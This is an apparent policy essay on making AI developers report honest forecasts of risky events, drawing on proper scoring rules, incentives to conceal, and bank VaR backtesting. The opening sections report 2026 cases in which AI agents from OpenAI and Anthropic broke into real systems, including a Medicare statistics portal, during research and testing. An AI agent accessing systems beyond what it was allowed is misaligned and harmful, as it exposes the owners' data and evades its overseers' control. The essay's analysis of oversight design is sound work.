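The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and on 10 September it emailed an address meant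 for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date in America. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) says an inquiry will examine why Australia's own agencies missed it. Without OpenAI's review and email, the question might well have resolved "no".

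In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July and that the tests went as far back as April.

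| Break-in | Date of the event | Public disclosure of whose AI did it | Gap | Source of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 21 July | About 10 days | OpenAI |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | Up to four months | Anthropic |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (US date) | 24 September | 98 days | OpenAI, through the Australian government |

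Suppose a regulator had collected forecasts for the first half of the year and settled them on 1 July. It would have recorded no break-in for either company, then had to reverse both results by October. A rule that settled each forecast a year after its deadline would have avoided these errors. The rule should also name a time zone, since a forecast ending on 18 June would have come out differently in San Francisco and Canberra.

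The wording would have caused arguments too, because the Medicare portal was open to the public and the agent took both public and non-public files. Australia's deputy prime minister said the information was not behind "a particularly high fence". OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face break-in as a "security incident during model evaluation", which is accurate but would help little under a rule that depended on whether the developer had reported an unauthorised entry. The table instead refers to files and commands that the owner had not opened to the agent, which the owner can confirm. Someone must still rule on doubtful cases, and Abaluck's five parts don't specify who. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that would use its judgment where no agreed source can settle a question.

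Reporting laws could shorten the delays. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Such laws also need to cover models still in testing, where all these break-ins occurred. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

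If a scheme uses reports to take money from developers, people will also stop volunteering information that could get them fined. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports, but a scoring scheme can't rely on voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both to penalize developers and to encourage voluntary reports may need separate systems. Here, that would mean a compulsory system for the events that settle forecasts and a protected one for near misses.

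### When the forecaster can change the result

Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI developer can affect whether its forecast comes true, because it decides how carefully to contain its agents, how hard to look for break-ins and what to tell the regulator.

In the simplest case, the developer hides the event. A proper scoring rule rewards the developer for predicting what the regulator will record. If the invented developer believes there is a 20% chance of a break-in but expects half of all break-ins to stay secret, it scores best by reporting 10%. It also gains $100 million by reporting the lower number, and comparing its forecasts with the official record later would not reveal anything wrong.

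The score also gives a developer a financial stake in the event after it files its report. With a penalty weight of $1 billion, a developer that reported 20% owes $640 million if the regulator records a break-in and $40 million if not. That $600 million difference gives it an incentive to prevent a break-in, as the public wants, but also to conceal one. Above 50% the incentive reverses, and a developer that reported 80% would owe $600 million less if the regulator recorded a break-in.

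*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this danger, using the example of a betting market on terrorist attacks that might encourage someone to commit one. It works out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for harming the person who pays for the forecast. This protection is expensive with many forecasters, because in the worst case its cost relative to an unprotected scheme grows in proportion to their number. A regulator using the squared-error penalty can avoid much of the problem by choosing events that any developer would put well below 50%. The invented developer could still report 100% and stage a break-in to earn a perfect score, but raising its report by 80 percentage points would cost it $800 million in delay and restrictions, far more than the $160 million penalty it expects if it honestly reports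 20%.

A report can change the outcome even if the developer does nothing further. Suppose a higher forecast brings more inspections, so that the chance of a break-in is 25% minus a quarter of whatever the developer reports. Only a report of 20% would match the resulting chance. But the developer expects a penalty of $160 million for reporting 20% and about $156 million for reporting 25%, because the extra inspections make a break-in rarer and the outcome easier to predict. Leaving aside its gain from low reports, it would do best to exaggerate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule encourages inaccurate reports in some situations, and errors above 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the error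 as small as they like if the forecast has only a limited effect on the event. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, which is a good reason to ask developers about one event at a time.

The developer also cares about what the regulator does with its report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating the forecaster for whatever she loses by answering honestly, then applying an ordinary proper score. For the invented developer, this would mean $10 million for each percentage point of risk it reported, or $200 million for an honest 20%. The payment would offset the developer's loss, but a legislature seems unlikely to vote to pay companies more for reporting greater danger. The regulator would also have to know the developer's stake. If a point was actually worth $12 million, the developer would still gain $2 million for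 each point it left out of its report. Boutilier shows that a regulator with a rough estimate of the stake can limit how far the forecaster departs from an honest answer, but can't guarantee honesty.

None of these payment rules would reveal a hidden break-in. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits, with penalties for failing them, and describes a simple class of rules that then removes the incentive to manipulate events. For the invented developer, hiding a break-in saves $600 million if nobody finds out. If half of all hidden break-ins eventually come to light, the extra penalty for concealment has to exceed $600 million. If only one in ten does, it has to exceed $5.4 billion. California's SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. Inspectors who raised the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two would deter concealment as much as a ninefold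 increase in the penalty.

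## Scoring the forecasts and setting the size of the penalty

Once a regulator has chosen events that will settle, it needs a penalty formula and a sum of money to multiply it by. Even at the $1 billion penalty weight used in the examples so far, the invented developer would do best to report zero for any event it privately thinks has a 50% chance or less of happening.

### Two scoring rules

The quadratic rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system", picking the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. He proposed scoring the square of the error.

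This quadratic rule, or Brier score, is the squared-error penalty from the earlier examples. For a developer with private estimate p and report r, the expected penalty can be rewritten as

λ[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = λ(r − p)² + λp(1 − p).

The report r affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. The developer therefore does best by reporting p, so the rule is proper.

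The logarithmic rule charges −λ ln r if the event happens and −λ ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty is

−λ[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is λ(r − p) / [r(1 − r)], which is negative when r < p and positive when r > p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at r = p, so this rule is also proper.

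Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) traces the logarithmic rule back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1992), a reprint of a paper based on a 1951 lecture, suggests a way to encourage people to give accurate probabilities and mentions its connection with information theory.

A regulator has many other rules to choose from. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general description of these rules in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes. Leonard Savage made them part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of his result. When the score is a reward, the score an honest forecaster expects can be plotted as a curve against the probability she believes. The rule is strictly proper exactly when this curve is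 strictly convex, meaning that it lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The more sharply the curve bends at a given probability, the more the rule punishes a small misstatement there.

### What a stake in the answer does to the report

The invented developer's gain of $10 million a point comes to b = $1 billion per unit of probability, since a whole unit is 100 points. The developer now minimises its expected penalty plus br. Under the quadratic rule its best report is

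r = p − b/(2λ),

or zero if that is negative. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report solves

p − r = (b/λ) r(1 − r),

which for small risks is close to r = p / (1 + b/λ).

The table shows the developer's best report for each of three private estimates, and the penalty it would owe if the event happened. The 1% row is for a rare event whose penalty the developer could pay, unlike that of the catastrophe.

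| Private estimate | Quadratic rule, λ = $10 billion | Quadratic rule, λ = $50 billion | Logarithmic rule, λ = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% (owes $7.2 billion) | 19% (owes $32.8 billion) | 18.5% (owes $16.9 billion) |
| 5% | 0% (owes $10 billion) | 4% (owes $46.1 billion) | 4.6% (owes $30.9 billion) |
| 1% | 0% (owes $10 billion) | 0% (owes $50 billion) | 0.91% (owes $47 billion) |

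Under the quadratic rule, the developer can understate its risk estimate by a fixed number of percentage points, which is five at a weight of $10 billion and one at $50 billion. Either reduction matters little for a 20% estimate but brings a 1% estimate to zero. Under the logarithmic rule, the developer can understate its estimate by a roughly fixed share, about 9% when the estimate is small, so the figure it reports for a rare event stays close to its actual estimate.

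At the same weight of $10 billion, this protection raises the penalty for the 1% event from $10 billion to $47 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. To get an equally accurate report of 0.91%, the quadratic rule would need a penalty weight of about $555 billion, and the developer would owe almost all of it if the event happened. Under either rule, a regulator can get an honest number for a rare event only if it can collect at least tens of billions of dollars. For precursor events with a probability of around 20%, the quadratic rule is probably good enough.

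*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) explains the difference between the rules with a general formula. When the stake is small, the distortion is roughly the gain from moving the report slightly, divided by the curvature of the score at that point. The quadratic rule's curvature is 2λ everywhere. The logarithmic rule's curvature is λ / [r(1 − r)], which is about 6λ at a report of 20% and about 100λ at 1%.

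They also point out that a receiver who knows the stakes can often undo the distortion. If the regulator knows that each point is worth $10 million to the developer, it can read every quadratic report of 15% as 20%. The developer has no reason to shade more in response, as long as each reported point still costs it the same amount. The correction fails for reports of 0%, because at a weight of $10 billion every developer with a private estimate between 0% and 5% reports 0%. It also requires the regulator to know the developer's stake, as Boutilier's compensation payments do.

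Under the logarithmic rule, a developer that reported exactly zero would owe an infinite sum if the event happened, so the regulator should set a lowest permitted report. With a floor of 0.1% and a weight of $10 billion, nobody could owe more than about $69 billion. Developers that would otherwise report less than 0.1% would all report 0.1%, and the regulator could not tell them apart.

### Why some shading always survives

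No finite penalty weight makes the developer completely honest. Under a quadratic scoring rule with a weight of $50 billion, a developer that lowers its honest estimate by a tenth of a percentage point gains $1 million and adds $50,000 to its expected penalty. If it lowers the estimate by a hundredth of a point, it gains $100,000 and adds $500. The gain shrinks in proportion to the lie, while the added penalty shrinks with the lie's square, so a small enough lie is always profitable.

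deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a similar result for a different declaration. A company that deploys an AI system declares what mix of tasks the system will handle. An auditor tests it on tasks drawn from the declared mix, so the company can improve its chance of passing by claiming more easy tasks than it really has. The regulator then looks at the system's actual traffic and charges the company a quadratic score on its declaration, multiplied by λ.

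The company would never accept an extra penalty larger than V, the value of passing the audit. The distance between the declared mix and the true one, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps, is therefore at most √(V/λ). To halve this bound, the regulator has to quadruple λ. If the chance of passing changes smoothly with the declaration, the misstatement shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/λ, as it does for the invented developer. deVadoss concludes that the penalty limits how much failure a false declaration can hide, and that a regulator should set λ according to how much hidden failure it will tolerate.

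The paper's figures come from simulations of 500 invented worlds, each with eight kinds of task. With no penalty, the company declared the true mix in 2.4% of worlds, and systems that were too unreliable passed the audit 45.7% of the time. With λ at ten times the value of passing, the company was truthful in 87.6% of worlds, and unreliable systems passed 0.21% of the time, almost the same rate as under full honesty. Some companies appear perfectly truthful only because they had to choose from a limited list of declarations that excluded very small lies. The λ needed to make the truth the best choice on that list had a median of 1.33 times the value of passing but reached 939 times in the worst world.

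All of this evidence is synthetic, and deVadoss tested no real AI system. The paper also concerns declared use, which is much easier to check than the risk of catastrophe. Cloud and platform logs show a busy system's mix of tasks, but a regulator that can't see that traffic can't assess the penalty. The argument about small lies also applies to a forecast of a break-in, but the simulated success rates don't.

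### When the regulator answers yes or no

The formula b/(2λ) assumes that the developer gains the same amount from each percentage point it takes off its declared risk. But regulators often allow a release only if the declared risk is below a threshold. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to the developer. Under the quadratic rule with a weight of $10 billion, the developer will understate the risk by up to √(1/10), or about 32 percentage points, to get below the threshold. The square-root bound, which shrinks more slowly as the weight increases, therefore applies to these decisions, because the developer's understatement can reach it.

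Lovén and Tarkoma show that a regulator can still make the right decision by choosing an approval rule that accounts for how people will exaggerate to satisfy it. They build on Boutilier's model of a forecaster with a stake in the outcome. In their running example, an AI agent reports its chance of success, and its supervisor wants to approve it only if the true chance is at least 40%. Approval is worth 0.09 units of quadratic score to the agent. The supervisor should approve reports of 70% or more, because an agent with a true chance of exactly 40% would lose 0.3² = 0.09 by claiming 70%, exactly what approval is worth. The loss would be larger for agents below 40% and smaller for those above it, so only agents the supervisor wants to approve will report 70% or more.

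A regulator that wanted to approve only developers with a private estimate below 10% would likewise need a bar well under 10%. At a weight of $10 billion, no bar is low enough under the quadratic rule, because a developer that privately believed the risk was 10% would gain $1 billion by reporting zero and add only $100 million to its expected penalty. The weight would have to exceed $100 billion before any bar worked. Under the logarithmic rule, a bar of about 1.7% works at a weight of $10 billion, because reporting such a low number adds much more to the expected penalty.

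With this bar, every developer with a private estimate between 1.7% and 10% would report exactly 1.7%, and nobody could recover their real estimates from the reports. The figures would badly mislead an insurer or another agency that used them, even though the regulator had approved the right companies. Setting the bar correctly also requires an accurate guess at what approval is worth. If approval were worth $2 billion instead of $1 billion, developers with private estimates of up to about 15% would get through. For most purposes, a cost that rises gradually with the declared risk seems better than a bar, because others can use the reported numbers.

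### Refunds

The penalties above would be ruinous even for an honest company. At a weight of $50 billion under the quadratic rule, a developer with a private estimate of 20% owes $32.8 billion after a break-in and $1.8 billion after a year without one, or about $8 billion a year on average. Nearly all of this is λp(1 − p), which it would owe even if it were perfectly honest. A developer could reasonably regard the scheme as a tax of $8 billion a year on working in the industry.

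The regulator can solve this by refunding a fixed $8 billion each year. The developer then pays $24.8 billion after a break-in, receives $6.2 billion after a quiet year and roughly breaks even on average. Its best report is still 19%, since it gets the refund whatever it reports. Gneiting and Raftery note more generally that a proper rule stays proper if you add a term that does not depend on the forecast.

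The developer's own report must not affect the refund. If the regulator refunded λr(1 − r), the average penalty that the report implies, a developer that believed the risk was 20% would do best to report about 35%, and would expect to make about $2.2 billion a year from the scheme. Basing next year's refund on this year's report would still reward misreporting, but a year later.

The regulator could avoid both this and the cost to taxpayers by giving each developer the average of the penalties that the others paid that year, so that the refunds add up to exactly what it collects. Lagziel and Lehrer proposed similar pooled deposits for fund managers. But each developer would profit from its rivals' accidents. If one of five developers paid a $32.8 billion penalty, each of the other four would receive $8.2 billion, which gives developers a strong reason not to warn a rival about a shared weakness.

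A refund may also depend on the outcome. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* treats two scoring rules as equivalent if one is a rescaled version of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the regulator could therefore forgive $23 billion whenever the event occurred, without changing which report is best for the developer. The penalty for a developer that had reported 1% would fall from $47 billion to $24 billion. This seems unwise when the developer can influence the event, because the refund would reduce its incentive to prevent the event by $23 billion. A developer that had reported 20% would owe about $16 billion and get $23 billion back, so it would profit from the disaster.

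Regulators should also avoid grading developers by their percentage improvement over a benchmark, a common practice in weather forecasting. Subtracting the benchmark's penalty is harmless, since the developer can't change it, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that dividing by it generally makes the score improper. Suppose the benchmark forecast is always 10% and the regulator scores a single event, dividing the developer's penalty by the benchmark's. If the event doesn't happen, the benchmark's penalty is tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the developer's. Even with no stake in the answer, a developer that believed the risk was 20% would get its best expected score by reporting about 0.3%. The distortion shrinks if the regulator averages over many independent forecasts before dividing, but a developer may face only a handful of scored events a year.

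### Paying the developer to find out more

An honest developer can still be ignorant, and a proper scoring rule gives it a reason to learn. Brier gave an example with ten forecasts of rain. His version of the rule counts the errors on both rain and no rain, so lower scores are better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasters scored 0.19 because they were able to tell wet occasions from dry ones.

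Suppose the invented developer could run a security test on its agents before filing its 20% estimate. The test has a one in four chance of raising the estimate to 65% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 5%. The average estimate would still be 20%, but the average value of p(1 − p) would fall from 0.16 to 0.0925. At a weight of $10 billion under the quadratic rule, this saves the developer $675 million on average, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for the test.

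This follows from the convex curve that Gneiting and Raftery describe. New information moves the developer from its original belief to one of several possible beliefs, which average to the original. On a convex curve, the average score across those beliefs is at least as high as the score at the original belief. Every proper rule therefore rewards useful information, but the size of the reward depends on the rule and its weight. At a weight of $1 billion, the same test would be worth less than $6 million to the developer. The developer would report zero after a reassuring result, as it would have without the test, and only 15% after an alarming one.

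A developer with a stake in a low report can still benefit from testing, because it can ignore the result and file the number it would have filed anyway. But it might prefer not to run a test if the result could hurt it in some other way, for example if a court could later order it to hand over a test showing a 65% risk and hold it liable for having known. A regulator that wants developers to look for problems should therefore require the most important tests rather than rely on the score alone to encourage them.

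## Testing the record of reports: what bank regulation shows

Bank supervisors have tested long records of risk reports since the late 1990s by *backtesting*, which means comparing past reports with what happened next. This is probably the closest precedent for a scheme in which AI developers report their own risk.

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is money from their owners that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, proposed a standard formula for the amount. The banks asked to use their own risk models instead, and in April 1995 the committee proposed letting them. This gave banks a conflict of interest much like an AI developer's, since a bank whose model showed less risk could hold less capital.

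### The 1996 test

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors were to check the models.

1. Each day, the bank's model produces a *value at risk*, or VaR. This is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days if it leaves its positions unchanged.
2. The bank compares this figure with its actual result for the next day. A loss larger than the VaR counts as an *exception*.
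3. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average.
4. The supervisor places the bank in a green, yellow or red zone according to the count.
5. The zone determines a multiplier. The bank's required capital is roughly its VaR over ten days times this multiplier, which starts at three.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard |
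|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank might argue, for example, that markets became unusually volatile and nearly every model failed. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically, except in the most extraordinary circumstances, and investigates the model.

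The current Basel standard took effect on 1 January 2023, although it binds banks only where national authorities have put it into law. It bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but supervisors still test the models by counting VaR exceptions. The multipliers are lower, but the surcharge for a bad record is still at most about a third. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also requires tests of individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must go back to the standard formula. Missing data count as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out the figures for a bad day.

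### What the test misses

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each count for models of different quality. The first, third and fourth columns below come from those figures. The other two are calculations that assume trading results are normally distributed and surcharges apply automatically.

| Share of days the VaR really covers | How far the VaR is understated | Chance of green | Chance of red | Average capital after surcharges (accurate model = 100) |
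|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 0.03% | 100 |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 3.0% | 96 |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 96 |
| 96% | 25% | 2.7% | 54.5% | 95 |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 80.5% | 91 |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone by chance in about 11% of years, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should stays in it in about 44% of years. The Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off could keep both kinds of error low, so it created a middle zone.

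The last column also shows that a bank that understates its VaR ends up with less capital on average, even after every surcharge, and that the bank that understates it most saves the most capital. The Committee chose the surcharges to bring capital back to roughly the level an accurate model would have required, so a bank that is caught loses little more than it had gained. Any real deterrent has to come from closer scrutiny and from the supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model. To deter an AI developer, a surcharge would have to exceed the gain from understating risk by enough to make up for the times when nobody notices.

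### How honest the banks were

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the figure of about 0.63 that an accurate VaR should produce. But the average was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

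Begley and his co-authors compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own usual record, because a market crash could explain the rise without any dishonesty. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. A bank short of capital might well take more or less risk, but an honestly reported VaR would change with that risk, leaving the number of exceptions the same. Under some simplifying assumptions, the result implies that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. The effect was larger for banks with big trading businesses, which had more to gain from understating VaR.

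The models of weak banks may simply have got worse at the wrong time. To test this, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones, where a bank already heading for yellow has less to lose from another exception. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for those expecting to stay green. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it includes only 24 observations of banks heading for yellow, and a bank with a bad model would also tend to have repeated bad quarters. The link with capital is stronger evidence. A conference paper by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova finds that banks with little equity chose less conservative modelling methods, which suggests how banks could understate risk without breaking any rule.

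The evidence on loans is stronger, and it concerns reported probabilities. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German records from 2008 to 2012 on 45 banks whose supervisors were approving their credit models one portfolio at a time. Once supervisors had approved the model for a portfolio, the capital the bank had to hold against each loan in it depended on the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower would default within a year. The bank reported the same kind of estimate for loans in portfolios whose models were not yet approved, but those estimates had no effect on capital.

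This allowed a direct comparison of two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. When capital depended on the estimate, the reported probability of default was 22 to 29% lower. Yet borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted slightly more often than other borrowers. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

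The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that someone at the banks knew about the risk. Yet Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered the estimate for an existing borrower when the loan's portfolio gained approval. The largest errors were in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues attribute this to the new incentives' effect on the models' performance, and say that their paper is not about outright fraud. An AI developer's risk estimates could become too low in a similar way without anyone deciding to lie, for example if managers questioned every alarming estimate and accepted every reassuring one. Advance approval of the developer's methods might not prevent this, since German supervisors had approved the banks' models.

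Other studies found that banks overstated their risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks and found two exceptions, where accurate models would have produced 74. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) also found that VaR figures tended to be too high at six large American banks between 1998 and 2000.

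Some of this caution may come from how banks measured their results. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. Banks earn fees even on days when their positions lose money, so including fees can make a loss that should have counted as an exception too small to count. The current standard excludes fees for this reason.

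But a bank may also have good reasons to exaggerate its risk. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, points out that supervisors penalise a bank for having too many exceptions but never for having too few. A bank with capital to spare loses little by exaggerating, and doing so keeps it safely in the green zone. A proper scoring rule would have penalised both overstating and understating risk.

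These findings are compatible because the banks' incentives changed with their circumstances. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that the same kind of VaR figures were highly conservative before the crisis but had too many exceptions during it, and that these were clustered. In a student research paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions at five Canadian banks during the crisis, against 43 expected, so the earlier caution had largely gone. Banks seem to have reported cautiously in the years when they had least to gain from understating risk. A supervisor who had trusted them in 2007 because of their excellent records since 2002 would have been relying on reports from those years.

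### Letting the bank set its own limit

In the mid-1990s Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a simpler scheme called precommitment. A bank would name the largest trading loss it expected over the next quarter and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty. The supervisor wouldn't need to inspect the bank's model.

Suppose capital costs the bank 1.25 cents a quarter for each dollar it holds, and the fine is $1.25 for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the limit. Raising the limit by a dollar costs 1.25 cents for certain and saves $1.25 if the loss exceeds the limit. The bank therefore does best by choosing a limit that it expects its losses to exceed 1% of the time. In general, that probability is the cost of capital divided by the fine, so a supervisor who knows the bank's cost of capital can infer from its chosen limit what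 the bank believes about its losses.

Ten banks tried the plan for four quarters in 1996 and 1997, in a pilot run by the New York Clearing House, and none exceeded its limit. This proved very little. If each bank had a 1% chance of exceeding its limit in any quarter, there was a 67% chance that none would do so over the four quarters. If each had a 5% chance, there was still a 13% chance that none would.

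Precommitment never became a rule. Supervisors had already agreed in January 1996 to rely on the banks' models and backtesting. Critics also objected that a bank would have to pay the fine just after a large loss. A bank close to failure might name a low limit and gamble, because it couldn't pay the fine if the gamble failed. Supervisors might also hesitate to collect the fine if that could make a weakened bank fail. A similar scheme for AI, in which a developer names the most damage its models would do to outsiders in a year, would face the same objections.

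### Too few observations

A bank tests its VaR about 250 times a year. A developer that files one annual forecast tests it once.

Suppose the invented developer declares a 1% yearly risk of a payable incident, but its private estimate of 5% is correct. It has a 60% chance of going ten years without an incident and an 8% chance of going fifty. A developer whose risk really is 1% has chances of 90% and 61%. If a regulator treated the first incident as proof of shading, after ten years it would have caught 40% of developers like the invented one and wrongly accused 10% of honest ones. After fifty years, it would have caught 92% and wrongly accused 39%.

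If the true risk of an incident is either 1% or 5% a year, one incident multiplies the odds that it is 5% by five. The regulator learns almost nothing from a single quiet year, which cuts those odds by only about 4%, so it would take 39 quiet years to cancel out one incident.

The table shows how many independent forecasts a regulator would need to have only about a 10% chance of missing a developer that shades its forecasts and about a 10% chance of accusing an honest one.

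| What is declared and what is true | Forecasts needed | Events that raise the alarm | One reporter | Five reporters, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a day, really 5% (a bank's VaR) | 105 | 3 | 5 months | 1 month |
| 1% a year, really 5% (a payable incident) | 105 | 3 | 105 years | 21 years |
| 10% a month, really 20% (a frequent precursor) | About 80 | 12 | Under 7 years | 16 months |

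These examples involve large lies. If the developer understated its risk by a quarter, as the German banks did on average, it would report a 5% estimate as 3.75%, and the regulator would need roughly 1,700 yearly forecasts to detect this. Behn and his co-authors could detect understatement of this size only because they had tens of thousands of loans and could compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower.

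To test a record of forecasts, a regulator needs forecasts of events that happen more often. Asking for the same forecast more often doesn't help. A 5% yearly risk of an incident is about 0.43% a month, so switching from yearly to monthly forecasts would give the regulator twelve times as many forecasts but no more incidents to check them against.

### What frequent precursors and pooling can add

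The test is practical for precursors that happen often. If a developer has minor containment failures in one month out of five but declares half that rate, a regulator could detect the understatement within seven years. The regulator would then know how honestly the developer reports minor failures. The developer could still understate how likely such a failure is to become a catastrophe, and no outcome will show whether that estimate was right.

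Pooling five developers would shorten the wait to 16 months if their failures were independent. They probably aren't, because developers use similar training methods and tests, and a new kind of attack could work on all their models at once. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks of one another in 2026 could reflect a shared weakness, although OpenAI's disclosure may also have led the others to check their own logs.

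If the correlation between any two developers' outcomes is ρ, then m developers provide as much information about their average rate as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five developers are worth about 2.3, and even a hundred would be worth only about 3.3. Ignoring the correlation also makes the test unreliable. In the extreme case where all five developers always fail in the same months, 16 months provide only 16 separate observations. The regulator would then wrongly accuse honest developers 21% of the time instead of 10%, and miss shading 35% of the time.

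The Basel Committee faced the same difficulty, because its probabilities assume that each day's result is independent of the others. It accepted that a sudden change in markets could produce ten exceptions with a single cause, in which case a supervisor might only require the bank to update its model quickly. An AI regulator could likewise count failures with a shared cause as one event, but every developer would then have a reason to blame its failures on a problem that others had too.

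Pooling also makes it harder to identify which developer is understating its risk. Suppose five developers each declare a 1% annual risk of an incident. Four are honest, but the fifth has a true risk of 5%. There is a 40% chance that none of them has an incident in ten years, compared with 61% if all five were honest. If an incident does happen, there is only about a 56% chance that it happened at the fifth developer. A pooled record can show that an industry understates its risk, and might justify a higher penalty weight for everyone, but it would be poor grounds for punishing one company.

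Pooling many different precursors at a single developer would usually be better. Twenty questions a quarter, each about an event with a probability of around 20%, would produce 80 forecasts in a year. These would be correlated too, because the same safeguards affect many of them, but the regulator would know whose record it was testing. The regulator should choose the questions itself and test the important kinds separately. Otherwise a developer could hide a few shaded forecasts about dangerous events among dozens of accurate ones about trivial events, much as fees hid trading losses.

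A regulator can run this kind of test even if a developer has replaced its model several times, because it compares each forecast with that forecast's outcome. Similarly, supervisors can backtest a bank's VaR even though its positions change every day, because they compare each result with that day's report. But a regulator can't infer from the safety of last year's model that this year's is safe.

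A developer's incentives may also change, as the banks' did when they ran short of capital. A developer has little to lose by forecasting honestly about a minor model, so even a hundred such forecasts are weak evidence of what it will report when a major release is at stake. The regulator should therefore keep a separate record of the forecasts that a developer filed just before important releases or while it was raising money, and give that record more weight than the developer's overall average.

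## Charging for declared risk and raising liability for low declarations

A regulator may need years to detect slight misreporting in a developer's record. To act sooner, it can charge the developer a filing fee that rises with the risk it declares. If the harm then occurs, the developer also owes extra liability, which is larger the lower its declaration was. The precommitment plan for banks worked similarly, since a bank that named a low loss limit could hold less capital but was more likely to be fined.

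### Balancing the fee against the liability

Call the fee F(r) and the extra liability L(r), where r is the declared probability. A developer with a private estimate of p expects to pay

F(r) + pL(r).

This sum is smallest where its slope, F′(r) + pL′(r), is zero. The regulator wants that to happen at r = p for every possible p, which gives the balance condition

F′(r) = −r·L′(r).

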